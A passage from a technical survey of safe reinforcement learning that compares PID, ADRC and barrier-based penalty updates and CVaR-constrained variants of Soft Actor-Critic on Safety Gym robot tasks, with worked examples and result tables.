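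- The integral term K_I I is the standard update, with K_I as its step size. It is still needed, because it is the only term that can keep λ above zero when the cost is steady and exactly at the limit.
- The proportional term K_P ξ depends only on the current violation. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, and it lowers λ as soon as the cost is below.
- The derivative term K_D ∂ responds to a rise in cost, even if the cost is still under the limit. It ignores decreases, so it never weakens the penalty because the robot is getting safer.

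The proportional term adds −mK_P dξ/dt to the right-hand side of the spring equation, where it acts as friction. CAL's quadratic term works in much the same way, since it also adds a multiple of the current violation to λ.

Suppose K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.001 and K_D = 0.01. The cost has jumped from 30 to 40, and the accumulated violation I is 160. Then λ = 0.15 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.41. If the cost drops to 20 by the next update, I is 155 and λ falls to −0.05 + 0.155 = 0.105. Under the plain update, λ would fall only from 0.160 to 0.155.

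PID control can't remove every kind of oscillation. In the two-policy example without entropy, no λ produces a cost of 25, so the robot has to keep switching between the two policies under any update rule. The proportional term helps when the policy changes gradually and passes through intermediate costs.

### Stooke and colleagues' experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller with PPO on Safety Gym. It updated λ once per round of data collection, using the undiscounted cost of recent episodes, and smoothed the proportional and derivative terms because these costs are noisy. The plain Lagrangian method oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments.

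The most detailed experiment used DoggoGoal2, the harder Goal task for the quadruped, with a limit of 50. With the plain update, a larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or K_P = 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any K_I above 10⁻⁴, while returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 10⁻¹. Stooke and colleagues also plotted the total violation over each training run against the final return. The proportional term achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that the plain update did not reach at any K_I. On three other tasks (PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1), it also reduced the total violation for K_I below 10⁻¹. Each setting had four runs.

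A fast plain update reduces reward because it makes λ oscillate. In a recording of λ on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 10⁻¹, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes, so the robot was learning either to avoid hazards or to collect reward, and seldom both at once. With K_I = 10⁻³ and a proportional term, the weight was much steadier and the robot could improve its reward in every round.

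The derivative term eliminated the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In two other tests, the experimenters raised the cost limit during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost rise to the new limit more slowly. The slower rise would be useful if a person were watching the robot and might need to intervene.

The constants still need tuning, which Stooke and colleagues did by hand. Like λ, the constants also have to grow in proportion to the rewards. To remove this dependence on reward scale, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning on PointGoal1 was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

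An independent comparison in *Saute RL* (2022), a paper about a competing method, is less favourable. It finds no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, both had a return of 2.91. PID control acts on average cost, which does not necessarily reduce the cost of the worst episodes. Its mean cost during training was lower, at 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the plain method.

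### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID constants rarely transfer from one task to another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from engineering that treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it and cancels it. In their model, the cost accelerates according to

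$$\frac{d^2 J_c}{dt^2} = f(t) - \lambda(t) ,$$

where f includes the effect of the robot's changing policy and all noise. An observer, which is a small running calculation, estimates f from recent costs and from the λ values already applied. The controller then adds this estimate to λ. The main text prints the equation with a plus sign before λ, which would mean that a stronger penalty raises the cost, but the appendix has the correct sign.

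The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly:

$$r(t) = d + (J_0-d)\,e^{-c_r t} + \big(\dot J_0 + c_r (J_0-d)\big)\,t\,e^{-c_r t} .$$

J₀ and J̇₀ are the cost and its rate of change at the start, and c_r sets how quickly the target approaches d. If the robot starts at a steady cost of 60 with d = 25 and c_r = 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. Without this schedule, the large initial violation would make λ rise abruptly.

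When the observer is written out, the rule becomes

$$\lambda = (k_p+\omega k_d)(J_c-r) + (k_d+\omega)(\dot J_c-\dot r) + \omega k_p\!\int (J_c-r)\,dt - \ddot r ,$$

where k_p and k_d are constants and ω is the speed of the observer. With a fixed ω and a fixed target this is an ordinary PID controller, so the new parts are the moving target and an ω that the algorithm adjusts from observed costs. Zhang and colleagues call PID a special case of their rule. This is slightly too strong, because reproducing their own PID baseline would require a negative k_d, which their method excludes.

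The experiments covered three robots on four tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of training episodes over the limit and the average cost on RacecarGoal, where a fast four-wheeled robot must reach goals. DDPG and TD3, both off-policy actor-critic methods, are the most similar to SAC in the study.

| Algorithm | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% / 54.2 | 72.3% / 49.0 | 47.1% / 30.1 |
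| TRPO | 64.3% / 43.7 | 49.3% / 30.9 | 34.0% / 22.0 |
| DDPG | 71.4% / 40.8 | 72.1% / 40.3 | 68.4% / 39.4 |
| TD3 | 75.3% / 42.6 | 73.3% / 41.6 | 71.2% / 39.7 |

ADRC helped PPO and TRPO considerably in these experiments but hardly changed DDPG or TD3. The off-policy results also varied by task. On CarCircle, ADRC lowered TD3's average cost from 38.1 under the plain update to 24.3, but on RacecarButton it raised the share of episodes over the limit from 72.5% to 84.5%.

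The share of episodes over the limit can also be misleading. The constraint applies to average cost, so a policy that uses its whole allowance will exceed the limit of 25 in many episodes. A method can lower that share by leaving much of the allowance unused, which seems to have happened on Hopper. With TRPO, replacing PID with ADRC cut the share from 39.3% to 0.9%, but it also halved the average cost from 24.4 to 12.0 and lowered the return from 1,448 to 1,081. PID was already within the limit on average and had the higher return, so it did better by the standard of a CMDP. On Swimmer, ADRC did better than PID on both measures, with a return of 35.7 instead of 27.7 and violations in 11.3% of episodes instead of 35.4%.

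The moving target and the adaptive ω both seem to contribute. With PPO on RacecarGoal, 79% of episodes exceeded the limit under PID and 33% under full ADRC. Removing one of the two parts from ADRC gave 54% and removing the other gave 65%, but the paper's two tables are inconsistent about which removal gave which figure.

### Replacing the multiplier with a barrier

Another option is to have no multiplier to oscillate. A different group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, present CSAC-LB, which keeps SAC and its safety critic but replaces the learned penalty with a fixed function of predicted cost. With x for the predicted cost minus the limit, the basic log barrier is

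$$\psi(x) = -\frac{1}{\mu}\log(-x) ,$$

where μ sets how sharp it is. The slope of ψ takes the place of λ. With μ = 10, the slope is 0.1 when the prediction is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.1 below. The penalty depends on the current prediction alone, so past violations have no effect on it and the lag of integral control disappears.

The logarithm is undefined when the policy is over the limit, which often happens at the start of training. CSAC-LB therefore uses a smoothed version with a linear part, which stays finite and has a nonzero gradient above the limit. Capping ψ at a maximum value would also avoid infinite penalties, but the gradient would then be zero where it is needed to make the policy safer.

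A barrier also keeps the policy somewhat inside the limit. In the two-policy example with μ = 10, the best mixture has a cost of 24.4 instead of 25. A larger μ reduces this gap but makes the penalty change more abruptly near the limit, so μ needs tuning too. The paper reports that CSAC-LB performed best overall in all its tasks and was the only tested method whose policy transferred from simulation to a real four-legged robot without further training, though these comparisons were made by the method's own developers.

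### Fixed, plain and PID multipliers compared

Spoor and colleagues tested the update rules against the best trade-off that fixed multipliers could achieve, in a study posted in October 2025 and revised and retitled in March 2026. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers on eight tasks, with ten seeds for each combination, which made 2,000 runs. They used another 480 runs to compare the plain update, PID and the best fixed multiplier at two limits per task. Every run lasted 35 million steps.

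Plotting return against cost for the fixed multipliers gives a curve called the return-cost frontier. Each point estimates the highest return available at that cost, and the slope is the return given up per unit reduction in cost. In the two-policy example, the frontier is a straight line from policy B to policy A.

The measured frontiers have different shapes. On PointCircle1, where the robot drives around a circle inside a boundary, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then barely rises. PointButton1 has a nearly constant slope. Hopper's frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steeper again. A limit of 25 can therefore be demanding on one task and easy on another. The best fixed multiplier also changes with the limit. On PointGoal1, it was 4.67 for a limit of 10 and 2.31 for a limit of 25.

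The next table gives return and cost for some of the comparison runs, averaged over the last 5% of training.

| Task and limit | Best fixed λ | Plain update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointPush1, 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
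| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID had a return of 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the plain update, but PID's cost was almost three times the limit. The plain update had nearly the same return and cost when its limit was 25, so PID mostly reached a different point on a similar tradeoff between return and cost.

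No update rule was best in every case. The plain update kept mean cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while PID and the fixed multiplier each did so in 9. The plain update never exceeded a limit by as much as 3. PID's largest excess was 17.8, on the two-legged robot Walker2d with a limit of 400, but it also exceeded a limit of only 10 by 17.5 on PointGoal1.

The comparison puts PID control at a disadvantage because it used only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 10⁻⁴ and no derivative term. The plain update's step size was 0.035, or 350 times K_I. At a violation of 17.5, the integral term would need about 2,700 updates to reach 4.67, the best fixed multiplier for PointGoal1 at the lower limit. If the controller updated once per epoch of 20,000 steps, it had only 1,750 updates. PID's high safety cost on that task may therefore reflect a slow integral term more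 than a flaw in PID control. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test more settings.

The fixed-multiplier results also support the earlier point that the right multiplier isn't enough. On HalfCheetah, the cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds, so some runs must have ended far below the limit and others far above it, as the two-policy example predicts. The standard deviation was 191 with the plain update and 62 with PID, which suggests that feedback made the cost more consistent across runs.

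### How far the PPO evidence applies to SAC

SAC-Lagrangian uses the same integral update, so it has the same lag. Wu and colleagues saw severe oscillations in their SAC-based algorithm when they removed its quadratic term, so the problem is not specific to PPO.

Controller constants tuned for PPO don't transfer directly to SAC-Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues updated λ once per round, after collecting about 13,000 steps. If SAC-Lagrangian updates λ at every gradient step and takes one gradient step per environment step, it makes about 13,000 updates in the same period, so a K_I tuned for PPO would be far too large. The violation also has a different scale if the signal is the safety critic's prediction, because a limit of 25 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5.

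SAC also adds delays, because both the safety critic and the replay buffer lag behind the policy, and these should make oscillation worse for a given step size. A proportional term can react quickly only to the signal it receives. If the critic underestimates the cost, even a perfect controller will hold the estimate at the limit while the true cost exceeds it. This may be part of why SAC with PID control did worse than CAL in Wu and colleagues' tests.

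The theory behind ADRC also fits PPO and TRPO better than it fits SAC. Zhang and colleagues bound how fast the disturbance can change by assuming that each policy update is small. TRPO enforces this and PPO encourages it, but SAC does not restrict the size of its policy updates.

The only direct comparison of SAC's and PPO's frontiers is a preliminary test in which Spoor and colleagues trained SAC with 15 fixed multipliers on PointCircle1, using five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO had the better trade-off. But they fixed SAC's temperature at 10⁻⁵, which nearly removes the entropy bonus, and used a very low actor learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The test shows that a frontier measured with PPO may not be the right standard for SAC, but it can't show which update rule suits SAC best because every multiplier was fixed.

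## Limiting the worst episodes instead of the average

Even if λ settles and the cost estimate is exact, SAC-Lagrangian keeps only the average cost within the limit. Yang and colleagues give an example in which each episode has two steps and the cost limit is 1.95. At each step, the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay where it is, for a reward and cost of 0. They say the Lagrangian method would find a policy that moves with a probability of about 0.9 at each step. Its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a cost of 2, which exceeds the limit.

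The exact optimum breaks the limit even more often. It moves with probability 0.975, so its expected cost is 1.95 and it moves twice in 95% of episodes. Any policy that uses the whole allowance must break the limit in at least 95% of episodes, because each episode costs 0, 1 or 2 and the average can't otherwise reach 1.95.

These episodes exceed the limit by only 0.05, which would rarely matter in practice. But a limit on the average doesn't restrict the size of a violation either, so it permits the policy described earlier, which spends every fortieth episode in a hazard zone.

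### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction ρ of outcomes. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(C) = \frac{1}{\rho}\int_{1-\rho}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

At ρ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and a smaller ρ is more cautious. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a safety cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, but its CVaR at ρ = 0.1 is 100.

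When ρ = 0.1, keeping CVaR at or below d also ensures that at most a tenth of episodes have a cost above d. If more than a tenth did, every episode in the worst tenth would exceed d, and so would their average, which is the CVaR. In the two-step example, the CVaR constraint allows at most 9.5% of episodes to have a cost of 2. The best policy then always moves at the first step and moves at the second with probability 0.095. The stricter constraint therefore reduces the return by 44%, from 1.95 to 1.095.

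Limiting the average cost also limits the cost of the worst episodes. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean. A designer who wants CVaR at ρ = 0.1 to stay below 25 could therefore use ordinary SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 2.5. This limit is usually stricter than necessary, because it guards against the case where all of the cost falls in the worst tenth.

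### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, constrains CVaR directly. SAC-Lagrangian's safety critic predicts only the mean of the future discounted cost. WCSAC adds a second network that predicts the variance, V(s, a), and assumes the cost follows a bell curve with that mean and variance.

The variance obeys a recursion much like the one for the mean. The discounted cost from now on is C = c + γC′, where C′ is the discounted cost from the next step on. Squaring this, averaging, and subtracting the square of the mean gives

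$$V(s,a) = c^2 - Q_c(s,a)^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a') + Q_c(s',a')^2\big].$$

Suppose the robot clips a hazard zone, at a cost of 1, and is then equally likely to end up on open floor or in a crowded corner. From the open floor, the future cost has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. From the corner, it has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. With γ = 0.99, Q_c is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and V is 13.7, so the standard deviation is 3.7. The variance comes from uncertainty about where the robot will end up and about the future cost from each place.

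To train both networks, Yang and colleagues use the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two bell curves on a single axis, it is

$$W = (Q_1-Q_2)^2 + \big(\sqrt{V_1}-\sqrt{V_2}\big)^2 .$$

The mean critic therefore keeps its usual squared error, and the variance critic minimises the squared difference between standard deviations. This second loss can bias the variance downwards because each target comes from one sampled next state. The network then learns the average of the sampled standard deviations, which is lower than the square root of the average variance. In the example, the variance target is 35.3 if the robot ends up in the corner and −7.9 if it ends up on open floor. If the code replaces the negative target with zero, the learned standard deviation is about 3.0 instead of 3.7.

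For a bell curve, CVaR has a simple formula:

$$\Gamma_\rho(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\rho))}{\rho}\,\sqrt{V(s,a)} .$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0 at ρ = 1, 0.20 at ρ = 0.9, 0.80 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.75 at ρ = 0.1. WCSAC then puts Γ in place of Q_c in two of SAC-Lagrangian's losses:

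$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\rho(s,a)\big], \qquad J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,(d' - \Gamma_\rho(s,a))\big].$$

Suppose two routes both have an expected discounted cost of 2. The first has a predicted reward of 10 and a cost standard deviation of 4, and the second has a predicted reward of 8 and a cost standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, SAC-Lagrangian scores them 9 and 7, so it ranks the first higher. WCSAC ranks the second higher, since with the same λ and ρ = 0.1 it scores them 5.5 and 6.6.

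The multiplier's loss weakens the guarantee, though. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ is below the limit in every state it visits, but the loss compares the limit with the average of Γ over replayed states. The earlier policy has a cost of 5 per episode in the open half of the layouts and 45 in the crowded half. If the robot can see which kind of layout it is in, and the cost comes at a steady, predictable rate, the variance in each state is close to zero. Γ is then about 0.5 in the open layouts and 4.5 in the crowded ones, averaging 2.5. That meets a discounted limit of 2.5, although the worst half of the episodes have a cost of 45 against an intended 25. WCSAC accounts for the uncertainty that remains once the robot is in a given state, but it averages over differences between states, as SAC-Lagrangian does.

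### A test with one hazard

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in StaticEnv, a Safety Gym environment with one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a random starting position. They subtracted 0.2 from the reward at every step to encourage short routes. The cost limit was 15, and each agent trained for 3 million steps. The table gives the results of 300 test runs per method, 100 for each of three seeds.

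| Method | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, ρ = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, ρ = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on average, but the safety cost of its worst tenth of runs was more than nine times the limit and more than twice that of the worst tenth under unconstrained SAC. Each version of WCSAC met the limit at its own risk level, but only the most cautious one kept the safety cost of the worst tenth below 15. Its return was 1.4 lower than that of unconstrained SAC, a difference equal to the deduction for seven steps.

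SAC-Lagrangian's cost was concentrated in its worst runs. The worst tenth contributed 14.18 to the mean of 14.3, or 99% of all cost. The worst half contributed all of it, so the other half must have had zero cost. A normal distribution cannot have this shape, because one with the same mean and the same CVaR at ρ = 0.1 would need a standard deviation of 73, which would give 42% of the runs a negative cost.

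A distribution like this can come from very few failures. The 300 runs had about 4,290 unsafe steps in total, and five robots stuck in the hazard for most of an episode would account for that. Yang and colleagues saw robots get stuck this way early in training. With only three trained policies per method, one bad policy could produce most of the difference between SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC. The result at ρ = 0.9 also suggests that chance played a part, because the formula adds only a fifth of a standard deviation there, yet the mean cost was less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's and the return was higher.

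The test did not compare WCSAC with ordinary SAC-Lagrangian under a stricter average limit. At ρ = 0.1, WCSAC's mean cost was 1.4, and any policy with a mean below 1.5 must keep the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes below 15. SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 1.5 would therefore have been just as safe, provided that it met that limit. The table shows that WCSAC's cautious setting produced a safe policy, but not that the variance critic was necessary.

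### Learning quantiles instead of a bell curve

The bell curve can misjudge the tail even when its mean and variance are right. Tetteh and Fleming's policy has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula gives a CVaR of 63 at ρ = 0.1, but the true value is 100. If only 1% of episodes had a cost of 100, the formula would be too high, giving 18 when the true CVaR is 10. When the cost takes one of two values, the formula is too low at ρ = 0.1 if between about 4% and 24% of episodes have the higher cost, and too high otherwise. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same general criticism, that the bell-curve assumption can fail when costs have a heavy tail or several peaks.

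Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, the journal version of the WCSAC paper, replace the bell curve with an implicit quantile network (IQN). This network takes a state, an action and a fraction u, and predicts Z_u(s, a), the discounted cost that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed. Training draws two random fractions, u and u′, and computes

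$$\delta = c + \gamma\,Z_{u'}(s',a') - Z_u(s,a) .$$

The loss weights the error by u if the prediction was too low (δ > 0) and by 1 − u if it was too high. At u = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles near the cost that a tenth of outcomes exceed. The algorithm estimates CVaR by averaging the predictions for several values of u drawn at random between 1 − ρ and 1. The rest of WCSAC stays the same.

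Yang and colleagues first compared the two versions in a toy game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. Riskier missions bring more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. In one variant, every spy serves for 100 missions, and total costs roughly follow a bell curve. Both versions kept the CVaR below the limit at every risk level ρ, though the bell-curve version was more cautious than necessary when ρ was low. In the other variant, spies who learn too little in their first five missions have to retire, so total costs fall into two groups. The quantile version stayed safe at every ρ, while the bell-curve version was safe only for ρ of about 0.7 and above.

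Yang and colleagues attribute that failure to the shape of the bell curve, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Under the game's reward formula, even a spy who always takes the safest option retires early only 22.5% of the time, so at least 77.5% of spies end up in the high-cost group. A bell curve with the correct mean and variance would then overestimate the CVaR at ρ = 0.1. The network may have learned too low a variance, which the Wasserstein loss could cause.

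They then ran both versions on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten seeds and 4.5 million training steps. The bell-curve version at ρ = 1 is effectively SAC-Lagrangian. The table gives return, mean cost and mean cost in the worst half of 1,000 test episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
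| Bell curve, ρ = 1 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Bell curve, ρ = 0.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantiles, ρ = 1 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantiles, ρ = 0.5 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the quantile version at ρ = 0.5 kept the worst half of episodes within the limit. On CarButton1 it did so with a return of 0.6, so the robot hardly performed the task. The bell-curve version at ρ = 0.5 exceeded the limit even on average.

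Much of the quantile version's advantage seems unrelated to caution. At ρ = 1, both versions constrain the ordinary mean, but the quantile version reduced the mean cost on PointGoal1 to 23.4, while the bell-curve version stayed at 40.4. Yang and colleagues found that the bell-curve version's multiplier quickly settled at a small value while the robot was still over the cost limit, which means its critic underestimated the cost. They suspect that quantile regression helps exploration and prevents overfitting, but they didn't test this separately.

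The figures for the worst half are hard to interpret. With the bell curve at ρ = 0.5, the average cost on PointGoal1 was 38.3 for the worst half of episodes and 37.2 for all episodes, so the better half must have averaged about 36. Such a small difference would be surprising in an environment that reshuffles its hazards for every episode. Tetteh and Fleming later trained SAC-Lagrangian on the same task in Safety-Gymnasium and measured an average cost of 48 across all episodes and 116 in the worst tenth.

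### Using the measured tail to set the multiplier

WCSAC's multiplier depends on the safety critic in both versions, so an underestimated tail leads directly to a penalty that is too weak. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* keeps the quantile critic for the actor's loss but updates λ from the recorded costs of recent episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho[\text{recent episode costs}] - d)\big) .$$

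This update needs no discounted limit, and it responds to differences between layouts, which an average over states hides. The algorithm, SL-SAC, holds λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps. It has three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to their parameter updates. The noise, which is the "Langevin" part of the name, is meant to keep the critics different from one another. It made the cost critic less stable, so that critic uses an ordinary optimiser.

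The paper proves a bound that helps explain why low risk levels are difficult. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ρ. This bound grows from 1.4δ at ρ = 0.5 to 3.2δ at ρ = 0.1 because CVaR at a small ρ depends on a small part of the distribution, where errors have less chance to cancel. In principle, the designer could lower the limit by this amount to be certain of meeting it. The experiments don't do this because δ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown.

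A second theorem states that the measured CVaR is never below the measured mean, so λ rises faster, or falls more slowly, than under the ordinary update. But this inequality follows directly from the definition of CVaR, and lowering the limit on the mean cost would have the same effect on λ.

SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, tying with WCSAC on one of them. It kept the mean below the limit of 25 on all ten tasks, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four and WCSAC with a quantile critic exceeded it on one. The experiments used five seeds with 30 test episodes each. The table shows return and mean cost on four of the tasks.

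| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

SL-SAC ranked first on four of the ten tasks when methods were compared by return within the cost limit instead of by lowest cost. All four tasks involved walking or running with a speed limit. On the four navigation tasks, other methods had higher returns while staying within the cost limit.

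The results don't show whether SL-SAC limits the cost of its worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming point out that its Safety-Gymnasium tables report only mean costs. The risk level was 0.5 for both SL-SAC and WCSAC, so even a policy that satisfied the constraint could have had some very costly episodes. In a separate test, lowering ρ reduced the average cost with little loss of return, while at ρ = 1 the cost often oscillated around the limit or exceeded it. This is evidence that the tail-based penalty helps keep the average cost within the limit, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures.

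### When caution prevents learning

A constraint on the tail can also make the agent too cautious to discover a safe route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears there and raises the cost sharply. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considers only the average takes the short route, but a cautious agent should take the long one. When the guard was rare enough, WCSAC took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route, so it never explored that route enough to correct the estimate.

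Their algorithm, ORAC, trains the same kind of cautious policy but collects data with a more optimistic one. It trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. When exploring, it adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the predicted reward and subtracts a multiple from the predicted tail cost, which makes unfamiliar actions look better. The margin in Wu and colleagues' CAL does the opposite, raising the cost estimate where critics disagree. The two are compatible because ORAC's optimism affects only which data the agent collects. ORAC found the long route in the maze. Because the agent deliberately tries actions whose cost is uncertain, ORAC suits a simulator better than a robot learning on real hardware.

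Tetteh and Fleming's results suggest that exploration is not the only obstacle. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of the worst tenth of its 100 test episodes is no more than the limit of 25. Their method, OQ-SAC, combines quantile cost critics with exploration adapted from ORAC and a fixed λ for each task. The table gives return, mean cost and worst-tenth cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC |
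|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 2,868 / 0 / 0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 2,877 / 0.1 / 1.0 |
| Ant, speed limit | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 |
| PointGoal2 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 |
| PointButton1 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 |
| PointPush1 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 |

On PointPush1, the worst tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's episodes averaged three times the cost limit of 25, although the mean across all episodes was only 8. Those worst episodes accounted for about 95% of the total cost, almost as large a share as in StaticEnv.

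No method kept the tail within the limit on any navigation task. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, Tetteh and Fleming also tried stronger constraints, including SAC-Lagrangian with a multiplier driven by the measured tail and quantile critics with the same kind of multiplier. As the penalty increased, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. The tail-driven multiplier used only the ten most recent episodes, so at ρ = 0.1 each update depended on the cost of the single worst episode, which is a very noisy signal.

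On the walking tasks, several methods produced tail-safe policies, and a model of the tail was often unnecessary. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean cost was tail-safe on every seed of HalfCheetah and Hopper. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lower cost limit also produced tail-safe policies, though with a single seed each. WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Walker2d or Hopper.

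Tetteh and Fleming suggest that limiting the worst episodes depends on whether the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can stay just below its speed limit in every episode, and all of OQ-SAC's test episodes on HalfCheetah were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using one seed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth cost reached 397. No setting was safe, so the test doesn't show at what point limiting the worst episodes becomes possible.

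Limiting the worst episodes may still be possible in navigation. Most of Tetteh and Fleming's policies trained for 1 million steps, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs for 4.5 million on Safety Gym's navigation tasks and kept the worst half of episodes within the limit. Limiting the worst half is easier than limiting the worst tenth, and on CarButton1 the robot did almost nothing useful. On PointGoal1, though, the return of 9.2 was about a third of unconstrained SAC's, so the robot was still reaching some of its goals.

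## Constraints that must hold in every state

A limit on average cost can also fail when the danger depends on where the robot starts rather than on chance. The earlier policy, with a cost of 5 per episode in open layouts and 45 in crowded ones, averages exactly 25, so SAC-Lagrangian leaves λ unchanged, even if the robot could cross every crowded layout at a cost of 20. WCSAC's CVaR limit can fail in the same way, because WCSAC adjusts its multiplier using an average over states.

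As Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, an average limit allows any particular state to be unsafe if the others compensate, and the user can't tell which states those are. They propose a state-wise constraint instead:

$$V_c^{\pi}(s) \le d' \quad \text{for every starting state } s \text{ from which some policy can meet the limit.}$$

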